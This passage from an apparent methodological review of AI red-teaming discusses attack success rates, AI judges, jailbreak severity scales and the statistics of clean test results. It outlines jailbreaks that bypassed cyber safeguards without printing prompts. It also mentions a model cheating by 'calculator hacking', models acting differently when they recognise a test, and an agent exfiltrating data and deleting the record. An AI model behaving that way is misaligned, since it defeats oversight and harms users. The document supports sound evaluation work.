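- how many times the tester tried, including the attempts that failed
- anything an AI tool suggested or wrote, and what the tester changed

The last item matters more now that AI tools help with every stage of the work. Park and colleagues had 71 students, most of them new to red teaming, attack a shopping assistant for 12 minutes without AI help and 12 minutes with it. The tools suggested prompts, flagged possible faults and drafted reports. With help, the average share of attacks that testers counted as successful rose from 4.0% to 14.2%, and the average tester tried 3.3 kinds of attack instead of 2.5. Part of the rise may be due to testers applying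 a looser standard for success, since the tools also flagged which answers looked faulty.

The help also had drawbacks. Some students said that after seeing the suggestions, they started writing similar prompts. The software drafted 160 reports, and testers submitted 150 of them unedited, so a reader would struggle to tell what the testers themselves had thought. A sensible precaution would be to have testers explore unaided first and write down their own judgement before seeing the tool's.

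### How people compare with automated attackers

Comparisons of people and machines on the same targets have produced conflicting results. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) compared entrants in an online competition with an automated search in 29 scenarios. At least one person succeeded in every scenario, while the search succeeded in 69% of them. Only three people attempted all 29. The best of them succeeded in 75%, and the other two did worse than the search.

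The collective result makes the humans look somewhat better than they were. In many scenarios, it compares a large crowd with a single run of the search, and the researchers expect that the search would improve a lot with several runs. But a crowd's variety is also an advantage, because each scenario needed only one person to think of something that worked. The researchers noticed no completely new strategy among those the search tried.

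*The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (2025) reports that automated approaches succeeded 69.5% of the time and manual ones 47.6%. But only 3–5% of users automated their attacks, and those with the skill to do so may already have been better attackers. OpenAI's GPT-Red outperformed human red teamers by a much wider margin.

For a well-defined goal, a developer with access to a tool as strong as GPT-Red should probably run it before paying people to attempt the same thing. Expert guidance can still make a search much more effective. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, it uncovered roughly ten times as many universal jailbreaks as random search did on both of the models that proved susceptible. This suggests that some expert hours are better spent directing a search than writing prompts, although random search is a weak baseline and the result doesn't show that experts would beat the best automated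 attackers.

### What it costs, in money and strain

Crowdworkers cost Anthropic at least $60,000, or about $1.50 per attack. Engineering and computing raised the bill at least tenfold. Judging STAR's conversations took another 1,622 hours, slightly more than the testers had spent producing them, so a team that budgets only for attacks may have nobody to read the transcripts. Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that smaller organisations may be unable to afford this kind of testing at scale.

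Judging will probably take up a growing share of the cost as qualified people become scarcer. Stronger safeguards also make dangerous answers harder to get. STAR brought in medical professionals and fact-checkers to judge conversations in their fields. Dividing the work this way lets a team save its scarcest experts for decisions only they can make. The skills testers need are changing too. One practitioner told Park and colleagues that the job is now to "manage the red teaming agents", which includes checking whether the agents' attacks are up to date and varied enough.

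The work can also harm testers. They read disturbing material, as content moderators do, but they also think up ways to produce it. *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem* (2024) warns that prolonged exposure to such material may contribute to lasting mental health symptoms, changes in personal beliefs and substance abuse. This warning is based largely on research into other jobs that involve trauma, because there was little direct evidence about red teamers. Pendse (2025), in *When Testing AI Tests Us*, looks for safeguards in professions with similar demands. Actors, for example, also inhabit unpleasant characters, and therapists and conflict photographers face other people's suffering.

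In 2022, Anthropic warned workers about the content and encouraged them to choose topics they could tolerate. People who reviewed other workers' conversations could preview harmful text, skip it, and use a group chat with one another and the research staff. In an optional survey, reviewers reported few negative emotions, and many workers said they enjoyed the task. But people who found the work upsetting may have quit or ignored the survey. The conversations were also short, so the results may not apply to someone who spends months testing models on child abuse or extremism.

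STAR gave testers rest breaks, let them opt out of tasks and paid them by the hour, so they lost no money by slowing down. Ahmad and colleagues recommend mental health support, fair pay and informed consent, and are particularly concerned about testers from marginalised groups. Matching testers to targeted groups makes that concern more pressing, because testers then spend hours on abuse directed at people like them. STAR found no clear gain from having matched testers write the attacks, so there is little reason to ask them to do so. Their judgements of the results did add something, but reading the results is also distressing, so a team that relies on those judgements should keep shifts short.

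One argument for automation is that it can spare people some exposure to disturbing material, but somebody still has to check the output. Feffer and colleagues used AI models for both the attacks and the scoring, and they still read accounts of murder, abuse and self-harm when they reviewed a sample of the results.

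## Judging and counting what testers find

Before a transcript of a model behaving badly counts as a finding, someone has to decide whether a policy covers the behaviour, whether the model broke that policy, how often the fault recurs and how severe it is. If the concern is misuse, they also have to decide whether the answer would help a real attacker. Published results often reduce these judgements to one percentage.

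### From transcript to finding

Whether the shopping assistant broke a rule by recommending a herbal product instead of a prescribed medicine depends on the developer's policy. If the policy only forbids diagnosing illnesses, the recommendation broke no rule, and the tester has found a gap in the policy. If the policy forbids advising people to stop a treatment, a judge still has to decide whether suggesting a substitute counts as advising them to stop.

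Mistakes at this stage can distort published scores. On OpenAI's test for hateful content, where 1 is a perfect score, GPT-5.5 got 0.868 and its predecessor 0.943. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), the lower score came from requests to translate text containing disallowed content, which OpenAI's policies allow the model to do. Developers have more reason to investigate a disappointing score than a flattering one, so errors in their favour are probably more likely to go uncorrected.

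A transcript may not be enough to judge an attack on an agent, which acts through software tools. Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *GreyZone*, built a benchmark of attacks on ten real agent applications. They point out that an agent's claim to have disclosed private data doesn't prove a leak. In one scenario, a seller tries to get a customer's order details from a shopping agent, and the benchmark checks the outgoing email for real customer data. A timeout doesn't count as resistance either, because the attack may never have reached the agent.

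Next, the tester needs to know how often the fault recurs. If it appears in 3 of 20 repeats, the observed rate is 15%, but a 95% confidence interval runs from about 5% to 36%. If the fault is mild, where the true rate falls in that range could determine whether to fix it now or later. A single verified case of a catastrophic fault is usually enough to act on.

### Grading severity

In June 2026, a disagreement about the severity of a finding led Anthropic to take its frontier model Claude Fable 5 offline. Amazon researchers had got past the model's cyber safeguards. It identified several software vulnerabilities for them and wrote code showing how to exploit one. According to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), the US government told Anthropic that the model was a national security threat. The government imposed export controls three days after the model's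 release, and Anthropic suspended access for everyone.

Anthropic accepted that the bypass worked but disputed that it was dangerous. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that less capable models, including GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities, and that every model the company tested could write the same exploit demonstration. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security, read the Amazon report at Anthropic's request and told Axios that the researchers had asked the model what normal defenders would ask. The government lifted the controls on June 30.

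Anthropic has since worked with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a draft scale for cyber jailbreaks. It runs from 0 to 4, and each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. Reviewers score a jailbreak on four axes:

| Axis | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Existing tools, including weaker models, can do as much | The output significantly speeds up even experts |
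| Breadth | Works on a single vulnerability | Works on many kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponisation | Needs skilled prompting and many retries | Works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | Takes months of specialist work to find | Already public |

A jailbreak that scores zero for capability gain gets level 0 without further scoring. Otherwise, the sum of the four scores sets a minimum level, which reviewers can raise but not lower. Anthropic illustrates the zero score with Log4Shell, a software flaw that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to discover the flaw at that time would have been serious, but it would score zero today because every scanner detects the flaw.

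Comparing a jailbreak with existing tools is a sensible way to decide how urgently to respond. But a jailbreak's score can then fall because a competitor has released an equally capable model with weak safeguards, which leaves the world no safer. Anthropic also has a stake in the scale. It published the draft just after the Fable dispute, and the capability-gain axis favours its side. Amazon's involvement is some reassurance, but people outside the affected company should score jailbreaks.

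Agents need a different severity scale, one based on what they do. *Beyond Attack-Success Rate* (2026) proposes grading each run by the worst action the agent took. Grading this way showed that a defence with an apparent attack success rate of zero had let through an action outside the agent's permitted scope. A panel of AI judges mostly reproduced the grades but tended to miss chains of escalating actions, such as sending data to an outsider and then deleting the record of the transfer.

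### What AI judges add and distort

People can't read hundreds of thousands of answers, so developers and researchers leave much of the judging to software. The simplest kind looks for refusal phrases such as "I can't help with that". Other kinds are classifiers trained to recognise harmful text, or language models given written instructions. Developers and researchers use the results to calculate the attack success rate, the share of attempts judged to have produced the unwanted behaviour.

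*What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) examines how much the choice of judge matters. It begins with a review of 76 academic papers on red teaming. Only five of those papers developed their own definition of harm, and 23 gave none. Most of the others borrowed a definition from earlier work or left the decision to the judging software.

The researchers then ran eight judges from this literature on the same outputs. These were 2,080 answers, produced by using two attacks with 520 harmful requests on two older open-weight models, Llama 2 and Llama 3. One author hand-labelled the 1,040 answers from the weaker attack. That attack's success rate ranged from 1.9% to 7.7%, depending on the judge and the model.

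All eight judges rejected 918 of the 1,040 answers and accepted 10. They split on the other 112, which contained 39 of the 48 successes found by the human labeller. A judge can therefore agree with people on the vast majority of answers and still be unreliable on the ones that determine the result. Two of the judges even reversed the ranking of the models:

| Judge | Success rate on Llama 2 | Success rate on Llama 3 |
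|---|---|---|
| Human labeller | 4.2% | 5.0% |
| HarmBench classifier | 4.4% | 1.9% |
| OpenAI's moderation tool | 3.5% | 7.7% |

The HarmBench classifier missed 16 of the 26 human-labelled successes on Llama 3, mostly fake news and fake reviews. OpenAI's tool flagged 34 Llama 3 answers that the human labeller did not, and nearly all were refusals, typically of requests about bombs or other weapons. The success rate also depends on the cutoff. When a judge scored answers from 1 to 5, the rate was 4.6% if scores of 3 and above counted as successes, and 1.3% if only 5s did.

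Some of the disagreements were about what counts as harm. When asked for fake news, Llama 3 wrote an absurd story about pirates who demand a victim's underwear. Two judges flagged it as violent, and two treated it as parody. Wan and colleagues distinguish between compliance (whether the model did what the request asked) and harmful consequence (whether the output could hurt anyone). Judges weigh these criteria differently, usually without saying so.

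The study's limits include its single human labeller and its old, small models. Large differences also persisted whichever judge was used, with all eight judges rating the stronger attack at least 58 percentage points above the weaker one. Differences of a few points are much less trustworthy.

AI judges appear to do worse when the answers come from attacks. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) covers 6,642 answers that one AI judge had marked harmful, all from four open-weight models. Human labellers agreed in only 1,437 cases. On a balanced selection of these answers, four other AI judges did slightly better than chance. This overstates the judges' error rate in ordinary use, because the sample leaves out the many plain refusals, which are easy to judge. But a team that counts every flagged answer as a successful attack relies on the judge being right about answers like these.

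False alarms especially inflate the success rates of attacks that make many attempts. One attack in the study tried up to 10,000 variations per request, so it had many chances to trigger a mistaken verdict. In one comparison, it had the highest success rate of any attack before the researchers corrected for false alarms and the lowest afterwards. Adding more judges didn't solve the problem, because sometimes almost all of them agreed on the wrong verdict. The researchers recommend collecting several flagged answers for each request instead of stopping at the first.

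AI judges can also make a model look safer than it is. In *The Missing Compliance Class* (2026), small AI judges agreed with a frontier model on nearly four fifths of answers, yet they under-reported jailbreak success more than twentyfold because they misclassified compliance as evasion. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports that AI judges are generally poor at spotting unsafe advice in regulated fields such as finance, and better with explicit harms such as violence. An AI judge could easily miss the shopping assistant's advice about medicine for the same reason.

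AI graders can also underrate new kinds of fault. OpenAI uses an AI monitor to grade misbehaviour by its coding agents from 0 to 4, and people mainly review the 3s and 4s. To test the monitor on unfamiliar faults, OpenAI removed the description of each known type from the monitor's instructions, one at a time. The monitor still gave 95% of the level-3 cases at least a 2, but it gave fewer than half of them a 3. Most new faults of that severity would therefore have received grades below those that people usually review. OpenAI is developing extra checks to pick out unusual cases with low grades.

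A sensible team would have people check a sample of both the answers the judge flagged and those it passed. It should also report the judge's error rates separately for each type of attack, since MLCommons (2026), a benchmarking organisation, found that systematic blind spots can be missed in overall figures.

### Why 1% can also be 63%

Even with a perfect judge, an attack success rate can mean several things. Suppose an attack works on 1% of single attempts. If a tester makes 100 independent attempts, the chance that at least one works is

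1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%.

Two reports could truthfully give success rates of 1% and 63% for the same attack on the same model. The 1% is the share of attempts that worked, and the 63% is the share of requests on which at least one of 100 attempts worked.

Readers can't convert one figure into the other without knowing how the successes are distributed. The table compares two models, both of which give in on 1% of single attempts:

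| Attempts per request | Every request has a 1% chance | One request in 100 always works, the rest never do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% |
| 10 | 10% | 1% |
| 100 | 63% | 1% |
| 392 | 98% | 1% |

The first model will eventually help a patient attacker with almost anything, while the second has one specific weakness that the developer may be able to fix. Publishing results for each request would let readers tell the two cases apart.

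Gray Swan's 1.4% success rate for chemical misuse of GPT-6.2 Astra is for a single attempt. If 50 independent attempts each had that chance, at least one would succeed about half the time.

### When two rates are comparable

In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) discuss a published study whose researchers reported that their new attack on a version of Llama 2 succeeded on 89% of requests, against 31% for an established attack. The researchers concluded that their attack was more effective, but it had produced 392 answers per request and kept the most promising one, while the established attack had produced only one. An attack with just a 1% chance of success per attempt would succeed at least once in 392 attempts 98% of the time.

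The paper treats an attack success rate as an estimate of an underlying probability, which depends on the requests, the attacker's resources, the definition of success and how testers combine attempts. Comparing two rates is meaningful if they meet two conditions. The first is conceptual coherence, which means the underlying probabilities are worth comparing. The researchers give the analogy of a medical trial that compares two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on the old one, a flaw that a larger sample wouldn't fix. The second is measurement validity, which means each rate accurately measures the probability it is supposed to estimate.

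Chouldechova and colleagues tested how much repetition alone can achieve by sending 160 supposedly harmful requests to a small Llama 2 model without any jailbreak. They drew 50 answers to each request, with the model set to give highly random answers. For 83% of the requests, at least one answer counted as a success. An earlier study with the same requests had reported 31% for single attempts and 88% for the best of 17 jailbreak methods. The two studies used different judges, so the figures aren't exactly comparable, but they suggest that an elaborate jailbreak may add little to asking again. Chouldechova and colleagues say that anyone who proposes a new attack should show that it beats plain repetition.

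The requests themselves can make a measurement invalid, because a model that answers a harmless one gets a worse safety score for being useful. Some of the 160 requests were harmless, such as one asking how paid subscriptions to adult websites work. Ten were supposed to break OpenAI's rules on political activity. The researchers judged that complying with one of these would clearly violate the policy, complying with two clearly would not, and the other seven were borderline.

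Judges' errors can also create differences between models that don't exist. The expected attack success rate is

measured rate = (T × true rate) + (F × (1 − true rate)),

where T is the share of real successes that the judge catches and F is the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. Suppose two models both give in on half of attempts, and the judge is right 80% of the time on each. On model A, T is 76% and F is 16%, so the measured rate is 46%. On model B, T is 90% and F is 30%, so the measured rate is 60%. Model B looks much less safe, although the two are equally vulnerable and the judge is equally accurate on both.

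False alarms matter most for well-guarded models. If 1% of attempts succeed, and the judge flags 90% of the successes (T) and 3% of the failures (F), the measured success rate is 3.9%. About three quarters of the reported successes would be false alarms.

Attack success rates can still be useful. A developer can learn a lot by comparing one model's rates before and after a change, as long as it uses the same requests, attacks, number of attempts and judge, and checks that the judge is equally accurate on both versions. Chouldechova and colleagues exempt red teaming that aims only to show that a fault exists, because one good example can do that without a rate.

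### Effort, tools and budget

The UK AI Security Institute found a universal jailbreak of GPT-5.5 that produced prohibited content on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied, including when the model worked as an agent over many turns. OpenAI disclosed that the attack took six hours of expert red teaming to develop. A casual user would be unlikely to stumble on it, but a criminal group with the right skills could easily spend that long. OpenAI then changed the safeguards, but the institute could not verify the final version because of a configuration problem.

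A month later, OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) used this case to argue that "safeguard testing should match the adversary". If a developer claims that its safeguards can withstand experts, testers should use the strongest attack that experts could credibly mount within a stated budget, including any custom software. The institute's team had built such software for GPT-5.5. Tests with simple prompts would support only the narrower claim that the safeguards resist simple prompts.

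OpenAI asks evaluators to state whether they are measuring a model's full capability, testing safeguards or comparing models, because each needs a different setup. Comparisons need the same tasks, scoring and budget for every model. Reports should also state which tools the model had and how many tokens, hours and dollars the testers spent. Budgets can change results a lot. When the UK institute gave models 100 million tokens instead of 10 million for simulated cyberattacks, their performance improved by up to 59% and was still rising.

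The playbook also recommends reporting the expected cost per success where possible. If an attempt costs 50 cents and works 1% of the time, a success costs $50 on average, which would deter few serious attackers.

OpenAI warns that testers with too large a budget could overstate a problem. That is true, but developers benefit when testers assume a poorly funded attacker. Reports should explain why the budget is realistic for the assumed attacker and, ideally, show how results change as the budget grows.

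*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research nonprofit FAR.AI, compares models mainly by the estimated cost to an attacker of finding a universal jailbreak. Its researchers ran the same attacks on four models. They estimated that $58 was enough to find a universal jailbreak for xAI's Grok 4.5. They found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that finding one with their tools would cost more than $14,000.

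Those estimates depend on the toolkit. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* describes a universal jailbreak that did get GPT-5.6 Sol to help with cyberattacks. "Universal" also has more than one meaning. FAR.AI uses it for an attack that works on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain, while the UK institute's attack worked on every request the institute had.

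### Harmful text and actual harm

A well-documented jailbreak may give an attacker little help. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, criticize red-teaming exercises for ending as soon as harmful content appears. Testers rarely ask whether an attacker could use the content, or what the attacker could have done with a search engine instead.

The judging studies give this some support. The labellers for *A Coin Flip for Safety* counted an answer as harmful if the model went along with the request, even if the code wouldn't run or the instructions wouldn't work. Wan and colleagues used a similar rule for requests about weapons and hacking. Both studies can show whether an AI judge recognises compliance, but not how many of the "successes" were dangerous.

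Vaccaro and colleagues propose experiments that compare people with ordinary tools, the model alone, and people with the model. The uplift ratio is the performance of people with the model divided by the performance of people without it. For example, if 4% of participants complete a task with a search engine and 20% complete it with the model, the ratio is 5. The model-alone condition shows whether people contributed anything or just passed on the model's answer.

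A ratio can also mislead. Increases from 1% to 5% and from 10% to 50% both give a ratio of 5, but the second creates ten times as many newly capable people. If nobody succeeds unaided, the ratio is infinite, even if only one assisted person in a thousand succeeds. The researchers treat that case as a warning that calls for the highest scrutiny. Publishing both success rates along with the ratio would avoid most confusion.

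Large human trials can take months, by which time developers have released newer models. Researchers also can't ethically ask people to build real weapons, so they use safer substitute tasks, which may not predict performance on the real ones. Some researchers suggest estimating the uplift of minor new versions from benchmark scores and saving human trials for spot checks and worrying cases.

The objection holds for claims that a model is dangerous, which need evidence of uplift. It is weaker when the question is whether the safeguards work. A jailbreak that provides no uplift today still reveals a flaw in the safeguards, and that flaw could matter a great deal if the developer ships a more capable model with the same safeguards. Uplift is also irrelevant to faults that involve no attacker, such as the shopping assistant's.

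For misuse findings, testers can partly answer the question without a full trial by using the search-engine baseline described earlier, ideally with a weaker model as a second baseline. Anthropic made the comparison with a weaker model for the Amazon report, but only after the government had acted.

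## What it means when testers find nothing

Suppose a team spends 36 hours trying to get a voice feature to clone someone's voice, and it never does. This is a clean result, meaning the testing found no fault of the kind sought. Either the feature doesn't have the fault, or the testers missed it. Statisticians have a simple way to put an upper limit on how common a missed fault could be, but it relies on conditions that manual testing rarely meets.

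### The rule of three

In the ideal case, a developer draws n inputs at random from everything users will send, runs each one once, and finds no failures. If the model fails on a share p of inputs, the chance of this clean result is

(1 − p)ⁿ.

To get an upper limit on p, find the failure rate at which a clean result would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

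When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, which gives

p ≈ 3/n.

This is the rule of three, which works well for samples larger than about 30. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) urged surgeons to remember it whenever they read about a complication rate of zero.

If a model gets through 3,000 trials without a failure, the 95% upper confidence limit on its failure rate is 0.1%. This means that a model with a higher failure rate would have had less than a 5% chance of passing, not that there is a 95% chance that the true rate is lower. A model that fails 0.1% of the time will fail about 10,000 times in 10 million uses. Lowering the limit to one failure in 10 million would take 30 million trials without a failure. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) point out in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that safety test sets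 typically contain hundreds or thousands of queries, while deployed models process billions a day.

Finding no failures in a small sample is weak evidence that failures are rare. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (Singh, 2026) reports no security violations in 20 runs of an AI banking agent that was not under attack. Singh used the upper confidence limit for zero out of 20, which is 16.8%, as a reference rate. (The rule of three gives 15%. Singh's figure matches a slightly more cautious two-sided interval.) A reader who sees "0%" without a sample size can't rule out a true rate of one in six.

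The calculation also assumes that the judge catches every failure. If the judge catches only 70% of them, 3,000 clean trials support an upper limit on the failure rate of about 0.14% instead of 0.1%. Medical reviewers face the same problem, and *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises them to ask how thoroughly a trial's investigators looked for side effects, as well as how many patients they studied and for how long.

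Retesting can also make a clean result misleading. A model that fails 0.1% of the time has a 5% chance of passing 3,000 trials by luck. If the developer responds to each failed round with a fix that doesn't work and then tests again, the chance of at least one clean result in ten rounds of 3,000 trials is about 40%. A report should therefore state how many rounds came before the clean one.

### Why hand testing doesn't fit the rule

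Manual testers choose their inputs. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, shows that a clean result on one distribution of inputs puts no limit on the failure rate under another, unless there is some reason to think the two are linked. A model that failed on every request in Tamil could pass any number of tests in English. Gaikwad (2026), in *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation*, found a similar problem in a current open-weight model, where non-English prompts produced harms that English benchmarks missed.

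Choosing inputs is usually better than sampling them at random. If a fault appears once in a million ordinary conversations, a developer would need about three million random ones to have a 95% chance of seeing it. A tester who guesses what triggers it might find it in an afternoon. When good testers find nothing, that may therefore be better evidence than 3,000 random prompts without a failure, but nobody can convert it into a failure rate.

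Kaur compared two public sets of harmful test prompts, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 real queries to chatbots. The test prompts resembled one another more than three times as closely as they resembled the real queries, which is unsurprising because they were designed to cause trouble. They might still resemble real attacks, but Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks to compare them with.

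Hand testers' attempts also depend on one another. A tester who gets a refusal rewords the request and tries again, so the next result is partly predictable from the last. Statisticians correct for this by dividing the number of attempts by

1 + (m − 1) × ρ,

where m is the average number of attempts in a group of related ones and ρ is the correlation within the group. Suppose 3,000 attempts consist of 120 ideas, each tried 25 ways, with a correlation of 0.1. The divisor is 3.4, leaving the equivalent of about 880 independent attempts, and the upper limit rises from 0.1% to about 0.34%. If every version of an idea succeeds or fails together, only the 120 ideas count, and the limit is 2.5%. Kaur cautions that this correction is only approximate.

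Readers usually can't make even a rough correction, because developers don't publish enough. In the 2023 model card for Claude 2, Anthropic reported that 4 of 328 prompts had drawn a response judged more harmful than a standard refusal. It had sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, but didn't report how many were harmful. The published figures give a failure rate per prompt of between 0.33% and 3.09%, but users would care more about the rate per response. Across nine such documents from frontier developers, Kaur found only one result that gave exact counts of both harmful outcomes and trials.

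Finally, the people who use or attack the model after release are not the people who tested it. Singh examines an extreme case, in which an attacker does nothing until an evaluator approves the system and then starts interfering. If the evaluator can't revoke the approval and doesn't inspect anything afterwards, the expected number of extra failures is at least

H × (v − p) × (1 − γ),

where H is the number of tasks after approval, v is the failure rate under attack, p is the ordinary failure rate, and 1 − γ is the minimum chance that the evaluator approves a system nobody is attacking. With 10,000 tasks, failure rates of 50% and 1%, and a 95% chance of approval, that is 4,655 extra failures. A stricter test doesn't lower this number if it still approves unattacked systems as often. In Singh's randomised trials with the banking agent, switching on the attack after approval caused 1.98 extra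 security violations per four tasks.

Most real attackers first see the model when it is released, so they don't have to hide during testing. Singh found that continued monitoring with the power to revoke approval reduced violations from 12.00 to 3.81 per 24 assigned tasks, though part of the reduction may have come from the agent completing fewer tasks.

### What random samples can add

A developer can meet the rule's conditions more closely by sampling real use. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI does this. OpenAI takes a random sample of conversations with an existing model, cuts each one off after a user's message, and has the new model write the next reply. It then counts how often the new model misbehaves.

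The researchers compared replaying random conversations with testing on prompts that had previously made a model misbehave. They checked whether each method correctly predicted if each type of disallowed content would become more or less common after release. Among types whose real rate changed by at least a factor of 1.5, replaying random conversations got the direction right 92% of the time, compared with 54% for the prompts that had caused misbehavior before. Prompts chosen to cause failures can be very good at finding them and still reveal little about how often users will encounter them.

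Random sampling can also miss problems. For GPT-5.4, the researchers predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 of "calculator hacking", a form of cheating first seen in GPT-5.1, but the real figure was 35.2. They attribute most of the error to differences between the replay environment and the real product. The sample also left out business customers and API users. Ordinary traffic probably contains too few skilled attackers to show how well the model resists them.

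Ruling out very rare faults also takes very large samples. OpenAI's researchers preregistered the hypothesis that no new kind of misaligned behaviour would occur in ChatGPT traffic at a rate of about 0.003% or more. By the rule of three, ruling out a given fault at that rate takes about 100,000 conversations in which it doesn't appear. The study had roughly 1.3 million conversations from four releases, which was enough to attempt this, but few hand-testing teams could read 100,000 transcripts.

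Random samples can also help a developer estimate how many kinds of failure it hasn't seen yet. A classic method, the Good–Turing estimator, uses the number of kinds that have appeared exactly once. If 12 kinds of failure each appear exactly once in 2,000 random sessions with a coding agent, the estimated chance that the next session will reveal a new kind is 12/2,000, or 0.6%. The intuition is that if testers keep seeing new kinds of failure, there are probably more to come.

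The standard confidence limit for this estimate assumes that the developer fixed the sample size in advance, but a developer is likely to keep checking the estimate and stop testing when it looks good. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) derives an upper limit that stays valid however often the developer checks the estimate. The basic version still needs inputs drawn at random from real use, but the paper also extends it to test inputs from a different distribution and to labelling done partly by an AI judge.

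Near misses are also informative. A model might refuse a request 199 times out of 200, and a tester who tries it once will most likely record a clean result. Jones and colleagues estimate the probability that the model gives a harmful answer to each query. They found that the highest probability grows predictably as the number of queries increases. They fit a line to the ten highest probabilities from a small test, on a transformed scale, and used it to forecast the highest probability in a much larger set. When they forecast from 900 queries to 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true risk.

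A factor of ten is a wide margin, but a forecast like this is more informative than a count of zero failures. It assumes that later queries come from the same source as the test queries, so it doesn't cover attackers who adapt. The researchers also got most of their probabilities from the model's internal scores for possible next words. Outside testers often can't see those scores, and when they can't, they would have to estimate the probabilities by repeating each query many times.

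### How far a clean result should shift belief

The rule of three gives an upper limit, but someone deciding whether to trust a model may want to know how much the result should change their mind. Kaur measures this with a likelihood ratio, the probability of the result if the model is unsafe divided by its probability if the model is acceptable. Multiplying the prior odds that the model is unsafe by this ratio gives the new odds. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged, and a ratio of 0.1 cuts them to a tenth.

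For a clean result on n independent prompts, the ratio is

[(1 − unsafe rate) / (1 − acceptable rate)]ⁿ.

Suppose an unsafe model gives harmful answers to 0.1% of prompts and an acceptable model does so for 0.05%. With 520 prompts, the size of AdvBench, testers have a 59% chance of finding no harmful answers from the unsafe model and a 77% chance of finding none from the acceptable one. If they find none, someone who thought the model was equally likely to be unsafe or acceptable would lower their estimate that it is unsafe only from 50% to 44%.

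The test distinguishes poorly between the two rates mainly because 520 prompts are too few to reliably detect something that happens once in a thousand. The two rates are also close, but even if the alternative were a model that never fails, the ratio would be 0.59.

With more common harms, a modest test does much better. If the rates are 1% and 0.5%, 138 clean prompts are enough to halve the odds, and a clean result on all 520 lowers a 50% chance that the model is unsafe to about 7%. Kaur calculates how many clean prompts it takes to reduce the odds by different amounts:

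| Reduction in the odds that the model is unsafe | 1% against 0.5% | 0.1% against 0.05% | 0.01% against 0.005% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 |
| 10 times | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 |
| 100 times | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 |

The right row depends on how much worse it would be to release an unsafe model than to delay a safe one. If it would be 100 times as bad, and the model is as likely to be unsafe as safe before testing, the developer needs the bottom row. The largest of the eight public test sets that Kaur reviewed has 2,100 prompts, which is enough for every row of the first column but only the top row of the second.

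For rates below about 0.0014%, even 100,000 prompts without a failure wouldn't halve the odds. Kaur doesn't claim that any particular catastrophic harm is that rare, since nobody has measured most of these rates well. If one is, developers will need other kinds of evidence, or a stricter definition of failure that also counts borderline answers, making failures more common.

Kaur also calculates that at the 1% rate, a clean result on 520 prompts is stronger evidence than a single failure. At that rate, the unsafe model would fail about five times on average, and the acceptable one between two and three times. A single failure is therefore also evidence for the acceptable model, though weaker evidence than a clean result. This comparison doesn't apply when one failure would be a catastrophe, or when the question is whether the model can produce a harmful output at all. One confirmed example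 settles that question, and a clean result barely affects it.

### What a skilled search is worth

The same reasoning is kinder to expert red teaming, because a good search makes failures far more likely to appear if they exist. Suppose a campaign finds a serious fault in 90% of unsafe models and in 10% of acceptable ones. (Acceptable models can have faults too, and testers sometimes raise false alarms.) An unsafe model then has a 10% chance of getting a clean result and an acceptable one has a 90% chance, so the likelihood ratio is

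0.10 / 0.90 = 1/9.

Kaur measures this evidence in bits, each of which halves the odds that the model is unsafe. A single clean campaign divides those odds by 9, so it provides log₂ 9 ≈ 3.17 bits. Someone who started at 50% would put the chance that the model is unsafe at 10%. A fixed set of prompts would need about 4,400 clean results to provide as much evidence if unsafe models failed on 0.1% of prompts and safe ones on 0.05%.

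A clean result is evidence that a model is acceptable only if the campaign finds faults more often in unsafe models than in acceptable ones. If it finds faults in 90% of unsafe models and 85% of acceptable ones, five independent clean campaigns together provide only 2.92 bits of evidence. If both rates are 90%, a clean result provides none. An attack success rate alone can't distinguish these cases, because it doesn't show how often the same method would succeed against an acceptable model.

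The 90% detection rate and 10% false-alarm rate are illustrative, and real teams rarely know theirs. A developer would measure the detection rate by running the campaign on models known to be unsafe in the relevant way. Kaur notes that laboratories routinely build such models but almost never report how often their testers catch the fault. The false-alarm rate is even harder to measure, because someone must first establish that a model is acceptable.

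Measuring the detection rate precisely would also take many campaigns. If testers caught the fault in 9 out of 10 unsafe models, the 95% interval for the detection rate would run from about 55% to nearly 100%. At the low end, if the false-alarm rate stayed at 10%, a clean campaign would provide about one bit of evidence instead of 3.17. It could provide even less if models behave better when they recognise a test.

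The same evidence is also easy to count several times. An expert who sends 100 prompts, adjusting each one based on the last answer, has carried out one trial. For a second trial, the developer has to start again with different people who haven't seen the first team's notes. A company that treated the 100 prompts as 100 campaigns would claim an absurd 317 bits of evidence for safety.

### Planting faults to measure detection

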